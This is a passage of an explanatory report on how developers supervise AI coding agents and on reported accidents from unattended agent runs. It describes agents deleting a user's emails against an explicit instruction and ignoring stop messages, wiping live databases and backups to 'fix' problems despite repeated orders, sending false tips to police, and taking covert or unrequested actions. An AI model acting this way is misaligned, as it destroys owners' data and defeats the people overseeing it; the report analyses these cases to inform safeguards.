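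Two-thirds of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or steps, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because they are tired, short of time or have too much to read. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 other developers who also described spot checks instead of full review.

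Skipping the agent's reasoning can be sensible. Among respondents, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and a developer with that doubt learns more from the changed files than from the agent's account of them. But the files don't show which commands the agent ran or what it read. This may be why 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. A developer could search it after a problem without following every step during the run.

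### Automatic approval and interruption

A study Anthropic published in February 2026 measured how much independence people gave Claude Code. The median turn (the work Claude Code does in response to one message) lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months, but the longest turns had grown. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, the 99.9th percentile, which about one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

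Anthropic points out that the stable median could hide longer turns among established users, because many users were new and gave Claude less freedom.

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. According to the summary, use of full automatic approval was about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with 750 or more. The interruption rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

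Fewer approvals don't have to mean less supervision. A developer who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt the agent, because she can stop a mistake by refusing the next command. If she turns approval prompts off, she can still follow the work and step in when she sees, for example, that the agent is building a monthly summary instead of a weekly one. She then makes fewer decisions but may think more about each one.

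The figures don't show that supervision stayed equally good, though. Experienced users may give agents harder tasks that need more correction, and the people who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Users also can't interrupt a run they aren't watching. A better measure would be the share of mistakes that users stop in time.

Automatic approval is also an imperfect measure of trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026, a repost of Anthropic's text) says that part of the increase may come from users configuring the product to suit preferences they already had. Auto mode became the default in August, so people can now have automatic approval without choosing it, and later figures will be an even weaker measure of trust.

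Agents start some of the exchanges themselves. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. But an agent asks only when it recognises that something is unclear. If it assumes that weeks start on Sunday, the developer has to notice the assumption herself.

People who delegate whole tasks seem to keep working alongside agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found in Microsoft's internal data that developers who adopted an autonomous agent also used interactive agents about five times as much.

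### A company that doubled its output

If agents produce more work, someone or something has to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The target was based on the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

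The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by the end of the study.

AI probably caused only part of that increase. To estimate how much, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They estimate, in their main analysis, that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as the developer used it more.

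The size of the effect is uncertain. Averaged over all the months of AI use, the same kind of comparison gives an increase of about 22%. Two methods designed for when people adopt at different times give 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Productive developers may also use AI more, which would make its effect look larger than it is.

He and colleagues tested other explanations:

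- **Smaller pull requests:** Developers could have reached the target by splitting their work, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI tools tend to write longer code.
- **Longer hours:** Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.
- **Better models:** Models improved during the same months, and the researchers couldn't separate this from growing use. When they tested an invented release date, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

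The effect on review is clearer. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers were doing more work than before. If the earlier shares applied to 1,000 pull requests and the later ones to 3,100, the number with a human review would have risen from 890 to about 2,100, while the number without one would have grown ninefold, from 110 to about 990. The bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it, and the company relieved it mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing.

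He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet, and with fewer people reading the code, some may take longer to find. An approval without a comment also doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped reading the code.

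Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the median gap between these and AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

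*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the AI-assisted pull requests it studied closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is worrying because occasional contributors probably know less about what a change could break.

### Why releases rose less than code

Demirer and colleagues studied what happened after review, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They estimated how the developers' output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adopting an AI tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for others to use.

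| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The study's best-known result is that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The 180% adds up the effects of all three kinds of tool, while the 30% leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. For the other two kinds alone, commits rose by about 140%, so the gap is still large.

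The researchers compared each developer with a similar one from exactly a year earlier, because non-users in the same year might have used AI without leaving a public trace. To check whether people adopt new tools when they are busy, they also looked at two products without AI features. Developers who bought a GitHub Pro subscription were more active for a few weeks but showed no lasting gain. Those who adopted Docker showed a later gain of 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

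The release figures are less certain than the commit figures because the researchers had to leave out most developers, who had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted AI. Releases rose by 20% on average, but by 29% among Claude Code users and by about 1% or less among users of the other two interactive agents that the researchers examined separately.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

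(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the model, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43%, and ten times as much code raises it by about 59%, which is close to the model's upper limit. The researchers chose the exponent and the values 0.75 and 0.25 to fit the autocomplete results, so the exact limit isn't reliable. Interactive agents did better than the model predicts at the middle stages, probably because they help with those stages too.

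The limit also depends on human effort staying fixed. The company that He and colleagues studied had more people reviewing and let software do much of the checking, so more work could get through. Faster output after such a change doesn't show that the remaining checks are as good as before.

The gap could also have causes other than review. Developers have to test the product, decide whether it is ready and find users, and some may not want to release more often. New iPhone apps reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before.

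### From doing the work to judging it

LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) claims that evaluating code has replaced writing it as a developer's primary skill. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move resources to the later stages of development.

However, AI seems to have brought some managers back to hands-on work. In He and colleagues' study, managers had the largest proportional gain after adopting AI, about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers at different levels. Many of these managers had written little code before.

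People also don't necessarily use the time they save to judge the work more carefully. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) reports on an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 workers. AI made them more productive but didn't reduce their work, and the researchers warned that employers might expect the higher output all the time. In He and colleagues' company, activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. If the developer uses the hours she saves on the weekly summary to start two more features, she has three results to inspect.

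The main objection is that people who stop doing the work may lose the ability to judge it, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well. Balepur and colleagues cite a paper on how relying on AI can erode the skills needed to check its output. But that paper sets out a conceptual framework, and the students' weaker understanding of one piece of code doesn't show that they lost skills they already had.

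It's also unclear who benefits most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers. The study found that less experienced programmers used AI the most, but experienced ones became more productive. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers, and He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority. These results don't necessarily conflict. Developers who are less active on GitHub may still be experienced, and a company's junior engineers may be more skilled than other inexperienced programmers because they have passed its hiring process. The Utrecht study covers AI use only up to the end of 2024, before most of today's agents existed.

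The hopeful claim and the objection could each be right about different people. The developer can judge the weekly summary because she wrote the first version of the app and knows how it stores each run. Someone who has used an agent from the start may be just as good at saying what the app should do but less able to see why a Sunday run is missing. A study would have to follow both kinds of developer for years to find out how much this matters. Meanwhile, a company could have junior developers write some features themselves, or explain an agent's change before they approve it.

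### Video editors and other workers

None of these studies followed video editors. Between 2023 and 2025, an MIT working group interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies about generative AI, according to MIT Sloan. At that time, agents could not yet work in the background of an ordinary desktop.

Junior video editors could lose useful practice to AI agents. Adobe's assistant can sort and rename clips and synchronise cameras, which are typical jobs for an assistant editor. A junior who does this work by hand sees all the footage and can later compare it with what the senior editor kept. If an agent does it, she may see only the finished sequence. But she might also make her first rough cut sooner, which could teach her more. Results about programmers can't settle whether junior editors would learn more or less overall.

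Those results may not apply to other work. Version control and tests make a programmer's mistakes easier to find and undo than a misleading cut in a video or an email to the wrong person. Many software companies also expect a second person to review changes, so researchers can measure when those reviews stop. A freelance editor or small shop owner may never have had a reviewer.

Office workers also differ from the practitioners in the permission study, who could usually read the commands they were asked to approve, though some chose not to. An office worker may have no way to judge the same command. The effect of experience may not carry over to office work either. He and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which less experienced workers gained the most from AI.

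Time pressure and repeated requests probably affect other workers similarly, because neither depends on knowing how to program. But a programmer who skips the agent's explanation can still inspect the changed lines, while a video editor who skips it has to watch the video and compare it with the raw footage, which can take much longer than reading the explanation.

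## Reported accidents in unattended runs

Accident reports give some idea of what people lose when nobody checks an agent's work. Studies of everyday work measure how much people check, but not these losses. The reports usually start with a social-media post by the person affected, which news sites then repeat.

### Five cases and their sources

In February 2026, Summer Yue wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted emails from her inbox. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. SmarterArticles quotes her posts.

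The database deleted in April belonged to PocketOS, whose software is used mainly by car rental companies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, posted a detailed account on X. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

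William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also told his own story as a public service announcement. The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the messages the agent sent him.

The evidence for the other two cases is weaker. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a mass deletion on a developer's computer in September, based on a Reddit post that is no longer online. Anonymous sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet in October that an agent had deleted a finished television season, but the broadcaster, TV4, denies it.

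In the table, "disputed" marks what TV4 denies, and "agent's account" marks what rests on the agent's own explanation.

| | Yue's inbox, February | PocketOS database, April | Developer's files, September | Television edit, October | Baude's notes, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Suggest emails to archive or delete, then wait | A routine programming task | Change only a test copy of a project | Unknown | Update page numbers in old lecture notes |
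| Access | Her real email account | Enough to delete the live database | The real files as well as the copy | The server with the finished edit (disputed) | The notes and his current syllabus |
| Where the person was | Away from the computer, with her phone | Unclear, but nobody approved the deletion | Unclear | Unclear | At lunch |
| First wrong step | Deleted emails without approval | Deleted the storage that held the database (reason probably from the agent's account) | Deleted real files instead of copies | Deleted the edit (disputed) | Deleted files "by accident" (agent's account) |
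| When someone noticed | During the deletion | Unclear, but the deletion took nine seconds | Unclear, but the deletion took 103 seconds | By 14 October, over five weeks before the premiere | When he came back |
| Whether stopping worked | Not from her phone, so she ran to the computer | Too fast to stop | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody was there to try |
| What survived | Unclear | The data, according to Crane | Unclear | The raw footage | The files, through Dropbox |

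### A missing instruction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run gets too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, and the agent continues from that. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent no longer has it.

This probably happened to Yue. She had asked the agent for suggestions and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles, the agent appears to have dropped this rule when it condensed her mail. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger. A small test can't reveal a fault that appears only when there is too much text. Trying an agent on 20 old expense claims won't show the developer of the running app how it handles 2,000.

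The agent gave a different explanation. When Yue later asked if it remembered that it had to wait for her permission, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". But her question repeated the rule, so the agent could have given this answer even if the rule had been missing from the text the model received before it deleted the emails. A record of that text for each deletion would be much better evidence.

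Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent didn't need permission to delete anything. Read-only access would have prevented the loss even with the rule missing. An approval prompt would probably have worked too, as long as the harness enforced it. She wasn't expecting any deletions, so she would have known from the first prompt that something was wrong. A backup of the mailbox, or a delay before the mail service erased deleted messages, could have let her restore the messages, though neither would have stopped the agent.

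Yue also told the agent to stop, and it kept going. A stop request sent as a chat message works only if the model reads it and obeys. A button that ends the program doesn't depend on the model, but Yue couldn't end the program from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Users can now start tasks from a phone in products such as Codex, so they also need a way to end them from the phone.

### A wrong path

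The developer in the September case had told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the loss to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another.

Suppose the developer of the running app copies her project into a folder called "test". Inside it, a junction called "images" points to her original pictures. If an agent empties "images", it can delete the originals.

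An approval prompt might not help her, even if she reads it carefully, because it would show a path inside the test folder, where she told the agent to work. The harness would have to check where the path really leads and block anything outside the copy. She could also put the copy on a virtual machine that has no access to the originals. If the files were deleted, she could restore them from a backup on another disk or from the recycle bin, though files deleted by terminal commands usually skip the bin.

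In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old software project, and it ran a command that deleted the user's entire home directory, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. The lost data included the passwords stored by the Mac and couldn't be recovered. A prompt would have been more useful here, because the command pointed to the home directory and someone who understood it could have refused. But most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were just as clearly dangerous, so limiting the agent to the project folder would have been safer.

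It's unclear whether a wrong path also explains Baude's loss. The agent's explanation, its "own carelessness", doesn't identify a command or a folder. Tom's Hardware distinguishes his case from accidents in which an agent misjudges what to do and deletes something on purpose, but the only evidence it quotes for this distinction is the agent's explanation.

Baude could have avoided the loss without knowing the cause. To update page numbers, the agent had to edit the notes and perhaps read the syllabus, but it didn't need to delete either. He could have given it copies. An approval prompt would have delayed the work until he came back from lunch, but it would have given him a chance to refuse.

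### Removing an obstacle

The PocketOS agent ran into a problem during a routine task. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the agent chose to "fix" the problem by wiping the data. It deleted a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.

@IT describes two similar cases. An engineer at Amazon Web Services used the company's agent Kiro to fix a small bug in a tool that shows customers their costs. Kiro had an operator's permissions and decided the best solution was to delete the live environment and rebuild it. The tool was down for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions. In the other case, a user, Jason Lemkin, had told an agent from the software company Replit 11 times not to change anything. The agent still erased a live database, destroying more than 1,200 records, because it judged that recreating the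 tables was the "cleanest" fix.

In each case, the agent treated something the owner needed as part of the problem. If one damaged record stops the developer's app from starting, deleting the whole database may let it start, and an agent that checks only whether the app starts would then report success.

Neither Lemkin's repeated instructions nor PocketOS's prevented this. SmarterX, a company that produces a podcast about AI, says both Cursor's published guardrails and PocketOS's internal safety rules failed. It also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who argued that the main lessons are about the infrastructure rather than the model.

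Narrower access is the most promising remedy. SmarterX lists a single API token, a digital key that lets software give commands to a service, among the main facts of the case. If the token had allowed the agent to change records but not delete storage, Railway would have refused the command. The agent might then have tried to erase the data another way, so the token would have to block other ways of doing so too.

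An approval prompt could have prevented the deletion if it had shown that the command would delete the live database and its backups. A prompt that showed only the volume's ID would have been much easier to approve by mistake. Even if nobody had read the prompt, Crane could have cancelled the deletion if Railway had kept the volume for a day before erasing it.

PocketOS had backups, but SmarterX reports that Railway stored them in the volume that the agent deleted. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The OECD's entry of 27 April, which an AI system summarised, mentions "significant data loss". Two days later, Leib reported that, according to Crane, the data had been restored. The permanent loss was therefore smaller than it first appeared, though PocketOS still had about 30 hours of disruption.

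### Fast damage and late discovery

In the September case, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. Had the developer noticed at once and stopped it within five seconds, more than 2,300 files could still have been lost. Watching a run closely therefore gives little protection against a fast deletion.

The harness can react faster. For example, it could pause the run after 50 deletions and ask whether to continue, so the developer would lose at most 50 files before she could step in. This pause wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because a single command can delete a whole volume. That kind of command needs a check or a delay before it takes effect.

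Baude learned of the deletion soon after it happened because the agent reported it. Its report listed the deleted syllabus and notes as "not restored" and stated that it hadn't edited the page numbers. This was more honest than the reports many agents gave in benchmarks. If the agent had mentioned only that it had found one wrong citation, he might not have noticed that the 2023 notes were gone until he next taught from them.

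Other errors take much longer to find. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. A backup can't restore privacy once an agent has read a private file, and it can reverse a deletion only if it still exists when someone notices. Google's Gemini app keeps copies for up to 24 hours, which would last through Baude's lunch but would be too short for a mistake found two months later.

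### Backups and the television edit

The disputed television case is most useful as evidence about backups. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises Aftonbladet's original story. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company Mastiff gave an AI agent access to the server that held a finished season of *The Challenge*, and the agent deleted the whole project.

TV4's explanation changed during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about AI being involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that most production companies now use AI. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that an investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

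Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* took Lindqvist's comments to mean that she hadn't ruled out AI entirely. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 later found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 commissioned the programme, so it isn't an outside investigator, but it made its statement publicly, while Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what an agent was doing on the server. On this evidence, the case shouldn't count as an established AI accident.

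TV4 says that Mastiff's backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the season can be edited again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. Aftonbladet's sources put the lost work at several hundred days. The developer could have the same problem on a smaller scale if she backed up her running footage but not the project file that records the cuts. It would also help to try restoring the project once, because a backup can fail without anyone noticing until they need it.

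Baude's backup worked because Dropbox keeps older versions of files. Cross says this version history was outside Claude's reach, but Claude may have had some access, since it offered to try again from its browser pane if Baude couldn't restore the files from Dropbox himself. An agent that can open a backup service to restore files may also be able to delete them there, so it's safer to keep at least one copy under a password the agent doesn't have.

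Backups don't help when an agent has sent something to other people. The Insider also mentions an Anthropic report on unintended actions by Claude, which included sending the police a false tip about a murder. Agents also submitted 20 incomplete, false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Once the police or an embassy has received false information, someone has to find it and contact them to correct it. An approval prompt could have stopped these messages if the reviewer had known they were false. Blocking the agent from submitting anything would have stopped them whether or not the reviewer knew.

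### What accident reports can't show

Accident reports can't show how often agents cause accidents, because nobody counts all the runs that go well. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* cites 698 cases of AI systems taking covert, deceptive or unrequested actions between October 2025 and March 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected them. That would be about one case in 1,400 runs if agents completed a million runs in that time, or about one in 1.4 million if they completed a billion. Both run totals are hypothetical, and the true number of cases is also unknown.

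Chandler says such cases have increased in recent months. But more people now use agents, and more of them know that a story about one may attract attention, so the number of reports could rise even if each run became safer. Test results don't show how often accidents happen in ordinary use either, because researchers choose tasks that are likely to make agents overstep.

The best-known accidents aren't a representative sample. An alignment director who can't stop her own agent is more newsworthy than an accountant who loses a spreadsheet. Crane also wanted publicity. Hughes-Castleberry's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes him as writing that PocketOS would not be the last "unless this gets airtime". News reports can also keep repeating doubtful cases. In November, Tom's Hardware's article about Baude listed the television edit as an earlier accident that an agent had "reportedly"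 caused, without mentioning TV4's denial.

Claude was involved in three of the five cases in the table. It may do more of this kind of work than other models, so the count doesn't show that it is more dangerous. To compare products, researchers would need to know how many runs each had completed and what access users had given it.

These reports also don't show how often the remedies work. If read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a mailbox, the user may never know that it tried, and so would not post about it. The judgments above about what would have prevented each loss come from reasoning about single cases. Companies could test them by checking how often their systems block a destructive command and what the agent does next.

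All five cases in the table involve deletion, probably in part because people notice when their files are gone. Errors that are harder to notice are less likely to become news. Suppose Baude's agent had instead changed a correct page number to a wrong one and reported that the notes were ready. He might have found the mistake in front of his students, or never, and probably no one would have written an article about it.
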